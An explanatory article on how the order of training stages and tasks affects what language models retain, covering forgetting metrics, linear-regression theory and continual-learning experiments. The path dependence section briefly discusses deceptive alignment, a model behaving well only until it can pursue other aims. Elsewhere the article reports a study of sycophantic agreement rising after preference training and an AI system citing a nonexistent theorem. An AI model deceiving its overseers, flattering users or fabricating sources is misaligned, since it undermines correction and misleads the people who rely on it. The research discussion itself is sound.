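# Task and Stage Order in Fine-Tuning: How the Sequence of Training Changes What a Model Keeps

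## What training order means and how its effect is measured

Training order is the sequence in which a developer applies datasets and training methods to a machine-learning model. Language models, which are neural networks that assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, go through many rounds of training. Each round after the first starts from the model produced by the previous one and uses different data and often a different method. Every round adjusts the same weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, so a later round can weaken or overwrite what the model learned in an earlier one. An order effect is a difference in the final model that results from applying the same data and methods in a different order.

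Here, a task is one dataset or skill with its own test, such as school mathematics. A stage is one continuous phase of training that uses a single method and data mixture and starts from the model the previous stage produced. One stage can cover dozens of tasks, and a model can also be trained on a sequence of tasks with the same method throughout. Researchers have changed the order of both tasks and stages.

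### From pretraining to other people's fine-tuning

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the usual training sequence because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published the data and intermediate models for every stage. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources. A shorter phase, midtraining, adds 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge, and another extends the length of text the model can handle. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has little training in answering requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. For the version with 32 billion weights, training the base model took about 47 of 56 days on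 a cluster of 1,024 processors, and post-training took the remaining nine.

The content of training stages can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction examples and worked reasoning, material usually saved for post-training, into midtraining to prepare the model for the later stage.

Whatever order a developer chooses for its training stages, other people often fine-tune the model afterward. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can continue training it, and some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data.

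### What each method does to the model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts and answers. At each position in an answer, the update raises the probability of the example's token. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, teaching material on post-training, describes SFT as the stage that gives a model its question-and-answer format.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for one pair Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, write as

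$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big),\qquad r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model gives an answer probability $\pi$, and a frozen reference copy, usually the model from the start of the stage, gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference, rises more than the rejected answer's. The loss depends only on this gap, so it can also fall while both answers become less likely.

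In a reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the model writes its own answers, usually several per prompt, and is trained on their scores. The scorer may be a rule-based checker or a reward model, which is a separate network that rates answers. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, use both. A mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the reference solution and 0 otherwise, while a reward model grades open-ended chat. Their algorithm makes answers that score above the average for their prompt more likely and the rest less likely. If every answer to a prompt gets the same score, that prompt contributes nothing to the update, so an RL stage can learn only from the variety that earlier stages left in the model's answers.

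On-policy distillation also has the model write its own answers, but uses a teacher model in place of the score. For each token, the teacher computes its own probabilities given what the student has written so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) contrasts this with training on fixed answers, which gives no direct guidance once the student has made a mistake that no example contains.

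*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides training methods by the source of their text. SFT and most preference training use text from outside, while RL and on-policy distillation use text that the current model generates. Moving an SFT stage from first to last therefore leaves its examples unchanged, but moving an RL stage changes its training data because a different model writes the answers. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a later stage may inadvertently remove part of what an earlier stage achieved, which they call "stage-transition attrition".

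### The table of scores

Sequential training runs tasks or stages one after another without returning to earlier data. Joint training mixes all the tasks in one stage. Replay trains on tasks in sequence but mixes some data from earlier tasks into later training.

Researchers in continual learning, the field that studies training on tasks in sequence, keep a standard record of such a run. After every stage they test the current model on every task and enter the scores as one row of a table. Write $a_{k,j}$ for the score on task $j$ after stage $k$. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define the final average over $T$ tasks, and the forgetting of an earlier task $j$, as

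$$A_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}a_{T,j},\qquad f_j=\max_{l<T}a_{l,j}-a_{T,j}$$

Forgetting on a task is the model's best score before the last training stage minus its score at the end. A negative value means that later training helped.

The following table covers two tasks in both orders. All its numbers are invented.

| Order | Moment of testing | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | Before training | 40 | 50 |
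| | After the A stage | 80 | 56 |
| | After the B stage | 60 | 75 |
| B then A | Before training | 40 | 50 |
| | After the B stage | 45 | 78 |
| | After the A stage | 79 | 70 |

With A first, the final average is (60 + 75) / 2 = 67.5, and the forgetting of A is 80 − 60 = 20. With B first, the final average is (70 + 79) / 2 = 74.5, and the forgetting of B is 78 − 70 = 8. The order effect on the average is 7 points in favour of training B first.

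Forgetting is only part of the damage. Cai and colleagues give the name rigidity to a different failure, in which earlier training keeps a model from learning a later task as well as it otherwise would. They measure it as the gap to a model trained on the later task alone. A swapped pair of runs supplies that reference for free, since the first stage of each run is training on one task alone. B reaches 78 by itself and 75 after A, a rigidity of 3. A reaches 80 by itself and 79 after B, a rigidity of 1. For two tasks the final average is always the average of the two stand-alone scores, here 79, minus half the sum of forgetting and rigidity:

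- A then B: 79 − (20 + 3) / 2 = 67.5
- B then A: 79 − (8 + 1) / 2 = 74.5

Transfer is the general term for the effect, good or bad, of training on one task on performance in another. In the table, training on A lifts B from 50 to 56 before the model has seen any B data, a forward transfer of 6 points. Backward transfer runs the other way in time, and with A first it is −20. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, prove that the final average splits exactly into these parts:

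$$\text{FinalAvg}=\text{BaseAvg}+\tfrac{T-1}{T}\,\text{FWT}+\text{TLG}+\tfrac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

BaseAvg is the average before training, FWT and BWT are average forward and backward transfer, and TLG is the average gain during a task's own stage. The invented numbers give 45 + 3 + 29.5 − 10 = 67.5 with A first and 45 + 2.5 + 31 − 4 = 74.5 with B first. Backward transfer therefore accounts for 6 of the 7 points between the orders, which a reader could not tell from the two averages alone.

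Definitions differ between papers, sometimes enough to change the sign of a result. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a task whose accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages. Their formula measures forgetting from the peak and gives 0.3, while the older convention measures it from the score after the task's own stage and gives 0.2. They also measure intransigence, the failure to learn new tasks, against a jointly trained model, as does *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023). If joint training in the earlier example of tasks A and B brought B to only 72, B's score of 75 after A would give an intransigence of −3, an apparent benefit from the earlier stage, but a rigidity of +3.

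### Three comparisons that look alike

Many experiments compare sequential with joint training. Luo and colleagues, for example, used RL to train models on five sequences of reasoning tasks, and the sequentially trained models reached on average 88 percent of the jointly trained models' score. This comparison measures the effect of training in sequence but not the effect of order, because each sequence ran in only one order. The algebra tasks ran alphabetically, which put the harder integrals before the easier ones, and another order might have narrowed or widened the gap.

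Other researchers follow a single training sequence and test the model after each stage. This design takes little compute, because developers such as the Allen Institute release the intermediate models, and it shows when a behaviour appears. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks the tendency to endorse whatever the user believes in the smaller Olmo 3 model, and finds that the rate more than doubles after DPO and stays up through RL. These results don't show whether DPO would have had the same effect after RL or straight after pretraining. Comparing two released lines of models doesn't show this either, because the lines can differ in more than stage order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that Olmo 3's Instruct line starts from a checkpoint of its Think line and then continues on other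 data, so the two lines differ in training data as well as training history.

Only comparing a run that trains on A then B with one that trains on B then A isolates the effect of order. Cai and colleagues make this comparison for chat and mathematics, with two passes over each subject's data in both orders, and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) makes it for DPO and RL. The comparison is informative only if both runs use the same data, number of steps and learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

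Matching is harder for stages than for tasks. When *WildTrace* (2026) retrained Olmo 3, the learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for both DPO and RL. An experimenter who moves SFT to the end and keeps these settings also moves the largest updates to the end, and cannot tell whether the method or the step size caused the damage. Using one learning rate for all stages avoids this problem, but a rate that suits DPO may leave SFT barely trained. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times while varying the learning rate and other settings, so the published values are those that worked in the published order. A reversed pipeline that uses the same values is therefore at a disadvantage. No choice of settings can fully match RL stages, because the model trains on its own answers, which differ across orders even when the prompts are the same.

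Chance also affects the scores. A random seed is the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in a run, such as how the data are shuffled, and two runs that differ only in their seed end with somewhat different scores. Testing adds more noise. On 500 questions, a score of 75 percent has a standard error of about 2 points. The 7-point gap in the invented example would be convincing if each order were run with several seeds and its averages fell within a point of each other. If the averages for one order ranged over 8 points, a single pair of runs would be very weak evidence that order mattered.

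### Path dependence

An order effect is a case of path dependence, the general property that the result of training depends on the path taken to reach it. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety discussion site, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) use the term to cover how much models differ between random seeds, how much small changes in the set-up matter, and whether someone who inspects a half-trained model can predict the finished one.

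They ask for a practical reason. Suppose that midway through training a model can develop either a feature that makes it accept correction from its operators or one that makes it behave well only until it can pursue other aims. If path dependence is high, whichever feature forms first tends to persist, so a developer can test for it and intervene early. If path dependence is low, a more efficient structure may form late in training and erase both features, along with any safety property that had looked stable until then. High path dependence also has a drawback, since two laboratories that follow nearly the same recipe might end up with models that behave differently. Hebbar and Hubinger remained mostly agnostic about whether path dependence is high or low, and Hubinger's companion talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) analyzes the risk of a deceptive model separately for each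 case.

Commenters on the post disagreed. One would have bet on almost no path dependence in most current architectures, because training results replicate so well. Another said that in RL, different seeds often give quite different models, and added that low path dependence is very hard to prove, because it requires showing that two models behave alike on practically all inputs. Order experiments have the same problem, since two orders may produce models that score equally on the chosen tests but differ on inputs nobody tested.

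For language models, the question is whether early or late training decides how a model behaves. If the last stage decides, a developer can correct bad behaviour at the end, but anyone who fine-tunes the model later can reverse the correction. If early training decides, safety work belongs near the start, and a late correction may be only superficial. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies the effect of text about AI in the pretraining data on models that then go through SFT with 2.1 million examples and DPO with 150,000 preference pairs. No RL stage follows, so these runs don't show whether such an early influence would outlast the full training sequence of current models.

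## What theory proves about task order

Proofs about order effects exist only for models far simpler than a language model. Most concern linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the input's features and training adjusts the weights. Most later work builds on the setup in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022), which trains one linear model on a sequence of regression tasks and calculates how badly the final model does on the earlier ones.

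### Training as projection

Task $m$ consists of an input matrix $X_m$, with one row per example, and a vector $y_m$ of correct outputs. The model has more weights than a task has independent examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the task exactly. These settings form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, called the task's solution set. Evron and colleagues assume that the solution sets of all the tasks meet in at least one point $w^*$, a setting of the weights that fits every task.

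They train on each task by gradient descent until the error on it is zero. In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the point of the solution set nearest to where it started. If $\tau(t)$ is the task at step $t$, the weights therefore follow the rule

$$w_t-w^*=P_{\tau(t)}\,(w_{t-1}-w^*)$$

where $P_m$ is the orthogonal projection for task $m$: it drops a perpendicular from the current weights onto the task's solution set. The vector $w-w^*$ is the remaining error. A projection can shorten this vector but never lengthen it, so no task ever pushes the weights further from the common solution. A full training run multiplies the starting error by one projection after another, and the product generally changes when two projections swap places.

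Forgetting after $k$ steps is the average squared loss of the final weights on the tasks seen so far:

$$F(k)=\frac1k\sum_{t=1}^{k}\big\|X_{\tau(t)}w_k-y_{\tau(t)}\big\|^2$$

Each task's loss was zero at the end of its own step, so any loss on it now comes from later training. Evron and colleagues scale the data and the solution so that forgetting is at most 1.

### Two tasks in a plane

With two weights and one example per task, the solutions to each task form a line. Suppose the lines for tasks A and B cross at 60 degrees at the common solution. The starting error has length 1 and lies between the lines, 20 degrees from A and 40 degrees from B. The data are scaled so that the loss on a task is the squared distance from the weights to its line.

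| | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|
| Length of error after the first task | cos 20° = 0.940 | cos 40° = 0.766 |
| Length of error after the second task | 0.940 × cos 60° = 0.470 | 0.766 × cos 60° = 0.383 |
| Distance to the first task's line | 0.470 × sin 60° = 0.407 | 0.383 × sin 60° = 0.332 |
| Loss on the first task | 0.166 | 0.110 |

The loss on the second task is zero in both orders. Evron and colleagues average over both tasks, which halves the figures to 0.083 and 0.055. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the starting error and the first task's line, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two lines, the loss on the first task is

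$$\cos^2\alpha\;\cos^2\theta\;\sin^2\theta$$

Swapping the tasks changes $\alpha$ but not $\theta$, so the order effect comes entirely from where training starts. B is further from the starting weights than A (initial losses of 0.413 and 0.117, respectively), so training on B first removes more of the error.

The other two factors explain why moderate similarity causes the most forgetting. The angle between the lines measures how different the tasks' inputs are. If the lines nearly coincide, the second projection moves the weights only a short way off the first line, and $\sin^2\theta$ is small. If they are nearly perpendicular, the second projection shrinks the error almost to zero, and $\cos^2\theta$ is small. The product is 0.029 at 10 degrees, 0.25 at 45 degrees and 0.029 again at 80. Evron and colleagues prove the general version for any number of weights, where two tasks have several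 angles between them, called principal angles. The model forgets nothing of the first task, whatever the labels, exactly when each of these angles is 0 or 90 degrees.

Repeating the tasks changes which pairs have the largest loss on A. Each further pass over A and B multiplies that loss by $\cos^4\theta$, which is 1/16 at 60 degrees but 0.94 at 10 degrees. After the second pass the product of the two factors, now $\cos^6\theta\sin^2\theta$, is 0.012 for the 60-degree pair and 0.027 for the 10-degree pair, so the more similar tasks have the larger loss. The angle with the largest loss falls from 45 degrees after one pass to 30 after two, and approaches zero with further passes.

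The 10-degree pair also shows that the weights can be far from the common solution while the loss is low. If the error has length 1 after the first task, ten passes leave it at about 0.75, yet the loss on A is only 0.017, because the error lies almost along both lines. Evron and colleagues use this gap between distance and loss throughout. They can bound the forgetting for every possible pair of tasks, even though reaching $w^*$ can take arbitrarily long.

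### Arbitrary, cyclic and random orders

With many tasks and no control over the order, forgetting can be almost total. For example, suppose the solutions to each of 91 tasks form a line through one common solution, with the lines at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 90 degrees, and the starting error has length 1 along the first line. Training in order of angle turns the error by one degree per step and barely shortens it. After the last step, the error is perpendicular to the first line and still has 97 percent of its original squared length, so the loss on the first task is 0.97. The average loss over all the tasks is about 0.49. Training on the 0-degree task and then directly on the 90-degree task would have brought the error to zero and solved all 91 tasks.

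Evron and colleagues increase average forgetting by placing most of the tasks close to the first and the last almost perpendicular to them. For any number of tasks $k$, this gives a sequence whose forgetting is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the maximum of 1, so the worst case approaches that maximum as $k$ grows.

This cannot happen under a cyclic order, which repeats the same sequence of tasks, or a random order, which draws the next task by chance. In the example of 91 lines, moving between two lines picked at random removes about 30 percent of the squared error on average, while a one-degree move removes 0.03 percent. The damage comes from a long run of small moves, which almost never arises by chance.

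Researchers took longer to work out how fast forgetting falls. For random orders with repeats, the 2022 bound is proportional to $(d-\bar r)/k$, where $d$ is the number of weights, $\bar r$ is the average number of independent examples per task, and $k$ is the number of tasks trained on. With billions of weights, this bound is useless until the model has trained on billions of tasks. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on the number of weights by proving that fitting one task to the end is the same as taking one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a modified loss. SGD is the basic training algorithm that updates on one random piece of data at a time. For each task, the modified loss is half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solution set. Results about the last step of SGD therefore also apply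 to forgetting, and the paper's first bound from this approach shrinks as $1/k^{1/4}$.

Others quickly improved the exponent. Attia and colleagues reached $1/k^{1/2}$ in 2025, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) reached $1/k^{3/4}$ in April. The Kaczmarz method, which dates from 1937, solves a system of equations by projecting onto one equation at a time. This is continual regression with one example per task. In June, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) proved the rate $1/k$ for that method. Gemini Deep Think suggested a link to functional analysis, partly by citing a theorem that does not exist, and ChatGPT Pro then produced an elementary proof, which Dereziński and Dong checked.

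*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gives a different proof of the $1/k$ rate and applies it to forgetting in continual linear regression. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) notes that no continual-learning scheme can do better than $1/k$ in the worst case, and reaches that rate by adding a penalty for moving away from earlier weights. The 2026 proofs show that a random order achieves the same rate without the penalty.

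These proofs rely on each draw being independent of the previous ones, so they don't cover a single shuffled pass over $T$ tasks, which is closer to what developers do. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues gave the first bounds for that case, proving that shuffling alone, without repetition, prevents catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) quotes a better bound by Attia and colleagues, $13/\sqrt{k}$, which holds with or without repeats. The table omits constants, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent examples in any task.

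| Order | Proven ceiling on forgetting | Worst case known to occur |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, one pass | None below the maximum | Approaches the maximum |
| Cyclic, $T$ tasks, $k$ steps | Smallest of $T^2/\sqrt{k}$, $T^2(d-r_{\max})/k$ and $T^3/k$ | $T^2/k$ |
| Random with repeats, $k$ steps | $1/k$ | $1/k$ |
| Random, one pass over $T$ tasks | Smaller of $1/\sqrt{T}$ and $(d-\bar r)/T$ | $1/T$ |

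Random orders have better worst-case guarantees than cyclic ones, but these guarantees don't determine which order is better for ordinary tasks. In *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) derived exact worst-case bounds for the cyclic method. These bounds explain why it is faster than the random method when the equations are weakly correlated.

Neither bound is informative for a post-training pipeline with only three or four stages. The largest possible loss on this scale is 1, and $13/\sqrt{k}$ is above 1 until the model has trained on 169 tasks. Schliserman and Koren's bound is roughly $9/k$ on the same scale, so it first becomes informative at about the tenth task. Both bounds also cover only the average over random orders, and an individual order can do much worse.

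### Which order is best

A developer who has all the datasets can choose the order instead of drawing it at random. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) derived the first exact formulas for comparing orders, in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*. They keep the linear model and train each task to zero error, but drop the assumption of a common solution. Each task $i$ has its own true weights $w_i^*$, inputs drawn from a normal distribution, and noisy outputs. They measure error on the underlying task instead of on the training examples, so forgetting can be negative, which allows for backward transfer. The 2022 definition excludes this because a training loss that starts at zero cannot fall.

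Let every task have $n$ examples and the model $p$ weights, with $p$ larger than $n$, and write $r=1-n/p$. The part of the final average error that depends on order is

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}(1-r)\,r^{T-i}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\|w_k^*-w_i^*\|^2$$

The factor $(1-r)\,r^{T-i}$ measures how much influence task $i$ still has at the end. The last task has influence $n/p$, and each task overwrites that same fraction of the influence earlier tasks still have. Tasks that are far from the others should therefore come early, with the most dissimilar first, so that their influence has more time to fade.

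In an example where $n/p$ is one half, two tasks have identical true weights and a third lies at squared distance 1 from them. The order-dependent part of the final error is 0.33 if the differing task comes first, 0.38 if it comes second and 0.46 if it comes last. With only two tasks, this part of the error is the same in both orders. The order effect in the plane came from one particular starting error, and averaging over random inputs removes it.

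Minimizing forgetting calls for a different arrangement. Lin and colleagues find that the order should mix dissimilar tasks early on and put dissimilar tasks next to each other. If the tasks fall into categories, the best order alternates between them. Take two tasks of category A and two of category B, with squared distance 1 between categories, 0 within them, and $n/p$ again one half. Their formulas give these order-dependent parts:

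| Order | Forgetting | Final average error |
|---|---|---|
| A A B B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| A B B A | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| A B A B | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Alternating categories lowers forgetting by a fifth but does not change the final error. When the final error is the same, less forgetting means more rigidity, so the model learned the tasks less well when it trained on them. A researcher who reported only forgetting would recommend alternating, even though it does not improve the finished model.

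Their finding that forgetting vanishes as the number of weights grows calls for similar caution. With $n$ fixed and $p$ very large, $r$ approaches 1, and each task changes the model so little that there is little to forget and the final error approaches that of an untrained model. Lin and colleagues also trained deep networks on real datasets and report that the effects of task order were consistent with the linear theory.

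Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, built on this work. They credit Lin and colleagues with a further proof that, when a set contains one unusual task, it belongs in the first half of the sequence. Their own model is of the teacher-student type, in which a known rule (the teacher) generates the data and a second model (the student) learns from them. A few hidden factors $s$ produce both the inputs and the targets of every task, $x=A_\mu s$ and $y=B_\mu s$ for task $\mu$. A matrix $C^{in}$ records how strongly the input rules $A_\mu$ of each pair of tasks correlate, and $C^{out}$ does the same for the target rules $B_\mu$. When the inputs have many more dimensions than the hidden factors, the expected total error after the last task is

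$$\Big\|(C^{out})^{1/2}\big(I-(I+C^{in,U})^{-1}C^{in}\big)\Big\|_F^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix $C^{in,U}$ keeps only the entries of $C^{in}$ above the diagonal, which are the correlations between each task and the tasks after it. Reordering the tasks changes which correlations are above the diagonal, and this changes the error.

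For two tasks with the same target rule and input correlation $\rho$, the formula reduces to $\rho^2(1-\rho)^2$. It is zero for unrelated and for identical inputs and largest at $\rho=0.5$, so middling similarity is again the worst case, and again the order of two tasks does not matter. With three tasks it does. Suppose that A and B have correlation 0.7 with each other and C has correlation 0.3 with both. On a scale where the untrained model's total error is 3, the results are:

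- A, B, C: 0.188
- C, A, B: 0.096
- A, C, B: 0.075

To find general rules, Li and Hiratani start from equally correlated tasks and work out how the error changes when one pair becomes slightly more similar. With seven tasks and an average correlation of 0.3, making the first and second tasks more similar raises the final error, while making the first and last more similar lowers it. This effect has two parts. The first depends on how early the pair comes, and it lowers the error when similar pairs come late. Their periphery-to-core rule is based on this part and orders tasks from least to most typical. The second depends on how far apart the two tasks are in the sequence, and it lowers the error when neighbouring tasks are dissimilar. Their max-path rule is based on this part and picks the order with the largest total dissimilarity between consecutive tasks.

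The rules can give different orders. In the three-task example, periphery-to-core puts C first and max-path puts it in the middle, where the error is lowest. Both avoid putting C last, which at least doubles the error. In simulations, the periphery-to-core order beat random and reversed orders when the average correlation between tasks was high, but not when it was low and positive.

Li and Hiratani then tested the rules on image classification with Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in ten and a hundred classes). In one example, a network learned to tell cats from ships, frogs from trucks, and horses from deer. Over ten random seeds, its final average accuracy was higher when it learned horses and deer first and cats and ships last than in the reverse order. For the main tests, they estimated similarity from how well a network trained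 on one task did on another without further training. Both rules outperformed the alternatives in fully connected and convolutional networks. Bell and Lawrence, who measured distances between image tasks, had also found that placing dissimilar tasks next to each other worked better, though they had expected the opposite.

### Greedy orders and how they fail

Trying every order is impractical for more than a few tasks, since ten tasks have 3.6 million possible orders. A greedy method instead chooses one task at a time by a simple rule. Tsipory and colleagues study two such rules, both of which select the task that differs most from what the model already fits. Under maximum distance, the next task is the one whose solution set is furthest from the current weights. Under maximum residual, it is the one with the highest current loss. In the two-line example, both rules would put B first, which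 is the better order.

The reasoning is Pythagoras's theorem. The old weights, the new weights and the common solution form a right triangle, so

$$\|w_t-w^*\|^2=\|w_{t-1}-w^*\|^2-\|w_{t-1}-w_t\|^2$$

The longest possible step therefore gives the largest immediate reduction in the remaining error. Measuring losses also takes little compute. Tsipory and colleagues found that maximum residual worked as well when they estimated it from 1 percent of the data.

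Both greedy orders reduced the average loss faster than random orders on 50 synthetic regression tasks with 100 weights, and they also did better on 50 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 experiment was easier than it sounds, because the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed image network that had already learned the CIFAR-100 classes. They also added a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. They repeated the experiment with a network trained on a different dataset and with one that had seen only half the images. They prove that the greedy loss after $T$ tasks is at most $1/(eT)$ in the special case where each task's data leave only one direction of the weights free.

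But a greedy order can fail where a random one would succeed. For any number of weights $d$ from 30 upward, Tsipory and colleagues construct $d-1$ tasks with a common solution on which both rules finish a single pass with an average loss of at least $1/8-1/(4d)$. With 1,000 weights and 999 tasks, that is nearly 0.125, where the maximum is 1. In their demonstration, the loss on all tasks slowly rises as training proceeds. Random orders of the same tasks have the $13/\sqrt{k}$ guarantee. For 999 tasks this is 0.41, which is still higher than the greedy result, but it keeps falling as the sequence grows, while the lower bound for the greedy orders stays near 0.125.

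Tsipory and colleagues suggest that single-pass greedy orders slow down on ordinary random data because the rule uses up the large differences early. The remaining tasks resemble each other, so the weights move in small steps. If the rule may return to earlier tasks, the failure disappears, and the loss falls at least as fast as a constant times $1/k^{1/3}$. The authors also propose a hybrid that starts greedily and switches to a random order once the steps become short. It keeps the guarantee of random orders, and in their experiments it did better than random orders but worse than greedy ones.

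The advice to put dissimilar tasks next to each other assumes that only the final model matters. If a system has to perform well while it is still learning, similar neighbours can be better, because training on each new task then starts from weights that nearly fit it. Some experiments that favour similar neighbours train a separate model for each task, so forgetting cannot occur and only transfer counts. Tsipory and colleagues argue that these results complement their own. Some reinforcement-learning researchers choose an order by measuring how tasks help or harm each other, but Tsipory and colleagues' rules do not need those measurements.

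### Assumptions that language models break

The theory assumes that the model is linear, that it is trained to convergence and, in the work on projections, that a single solution fits all the tasks. Language models meet none of these assumptions exactly, and some of the mismatches matter more than others.

Stopping early seems the least serious. Developers end supervised fine-tuning long before the loss reaches zero. Direct preference optimization has no exact solution to converge to, because its loss approaches zero only as the gap between the two answers grows without limit. In a linear model, though, a few small gradient steps on a task shrink the error without reversing it. Dereziński and Dong's April theorem covers every update of that kind, so random orders still converge, with a constant that grows as the learning rate falls. The exact projection formulas and the figures of 0.166 and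 0.110 no longer hold.

The linear model is a larger simplification. The output of a very wide network changes almost linearly with its weights as long as training moves them only a little, which is called the neural tangent kernel regime. Evron and colleagues use this regime to connect the linear theory to deep networks. A network that learns new internal features during training is no longer in that regime. The theory assumes fixed input directions, but earlier training stages help create the directions in such a network, so the angle between two tasks depends on the order in which the model trained on them. Schliserman and Koren point to a 2026 extension of the forgetting theory to deep networks. The experiments by Lin, Li and Tsipory and their colleagues used image classifiers or synthetic data, not language models. The theory fits reinforcement learning even less well, because the model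 generates its own training data, so a task has no fixed input matrix to project onto.

The assumption that one solution fits every task fails most directly. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes tasks that contradict each other, for which forgetting the earlier task may even be desirable. Post-training data contain such contradictions, such as when one dataset rewards refusing a kind of request and another rewards answering it. Lin and colleagues and Li and Hiratani allow tasks to disagree, but only by assuming random inputs that no real dataset resembles. Tsipory and colleagues suspect that this assumption makes order look less important than it is. In a model with two weights, the solutions to two contradictory tasks form parallel lines. Training on the tasks in turn moves the weights back and forth between the same two points, however often it repeats, and the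 final model fits whichever dataset came last.

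## Reordering tasks in continual-learning benchmarks

The exact formulas of the linear theory do not hold for deep networks, so researchers measure order effects in them by training the same network on the same tasks in several orders. Few do so systematically. Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, complain that published benchmark results rarely even include the task order. They believed they were the first to study the effect of task order in continual learning, but Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2019) had already measured order sensitivity in *Scalable and Order-robust Continual Learning with Additive Parameter Decomposition*.

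### Reordering against reseeding

Bell and Lawrence began with gratings, artificial images of light and dark stripes, because they could control exactly how one task differed from another. Each task was to sort gratings into two categories. They generated 21 sets of three tasks, in which the second task differed from the first only in the angle of the stripes and the third differed from the first only in their spacing. A small two-layer network learned the first task, then the other two in one order or the other. When the angle task came before the spacing task, average forgetting was 0.11 higher and average accuracy 0.06 lower than in the reverse order, on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.0001).

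A second experiment compared reordering tasks with changing the random seed. It used 14 sets of six tasks, with random inputs and random category boundaries. The network learned each set three times: once as a baseline, once in the same order with a new seed, and once in a different order. A new seed alone changed average forgetting by 0.005 and average accuracy by 0.05. A new order changed both by significantly more (p = 0.012 for each). The experiment tried only one of the 719 alternative orders for each set, so it does not show how far apart the best and worst orders are.

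Bell and Lawrence's statistical design is unusually good for this field. They used pilot runs to calculate how many task sets they needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, then discarded the pilot data and generated new sets. They also used a stricter significance threshold because they ran several tests. They sampled many task sets, so the result does not depend on one peculiar set.

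### Curvature and the size of the later update

Bell and Lawrence's method for choosing an order rests on an account of forgetting by Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*. Let $w_1$ be the weights at the end of the first task, $w_2$ the weights at the end of the second, and $\Delta w=w_2-w_1$ the change between them. Close to $w_1$, the first task's loss $L_1$ is approximately

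$$L_1(w_2)\approx L_1(w_1)+\Delta w^\top\nabla L_1(w_1)+\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top H_1\,\Delta w$$

The gradient $\nabla L_1$ is the slope of the loss. The Hessian $H_1$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which gives the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, in every direction. If training on the first task ended at a minimum, the slope there is zero and the middle term disappears. The forgetting of the first task, measured as a rise in loss, is then

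$$F_1=L_1(w_2)-L_1(w_1)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta w^\top H_1\,\Delta w\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\Delta w\|^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. In the two-line example from the linear theory, the formula is exact. The loss there is the squared distance to the first task's line, so the curvature is 2 across the line and 0 along it, and half of 2 times the squared distance gives the loss back.

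Suppose a model has two weights, and its first-task loss has curvature 10 in the first weight and 0.1 in the second. Training on the second task changes the weights by 0.3 and 0.4, an update of length 0.5.

| Case | Calculation | Rise in first-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| As described | ½ (10 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.16) | 0.458 |
| Update twice as long (0.6 and 0.8) | ½ (10 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.64) | 1.832 |
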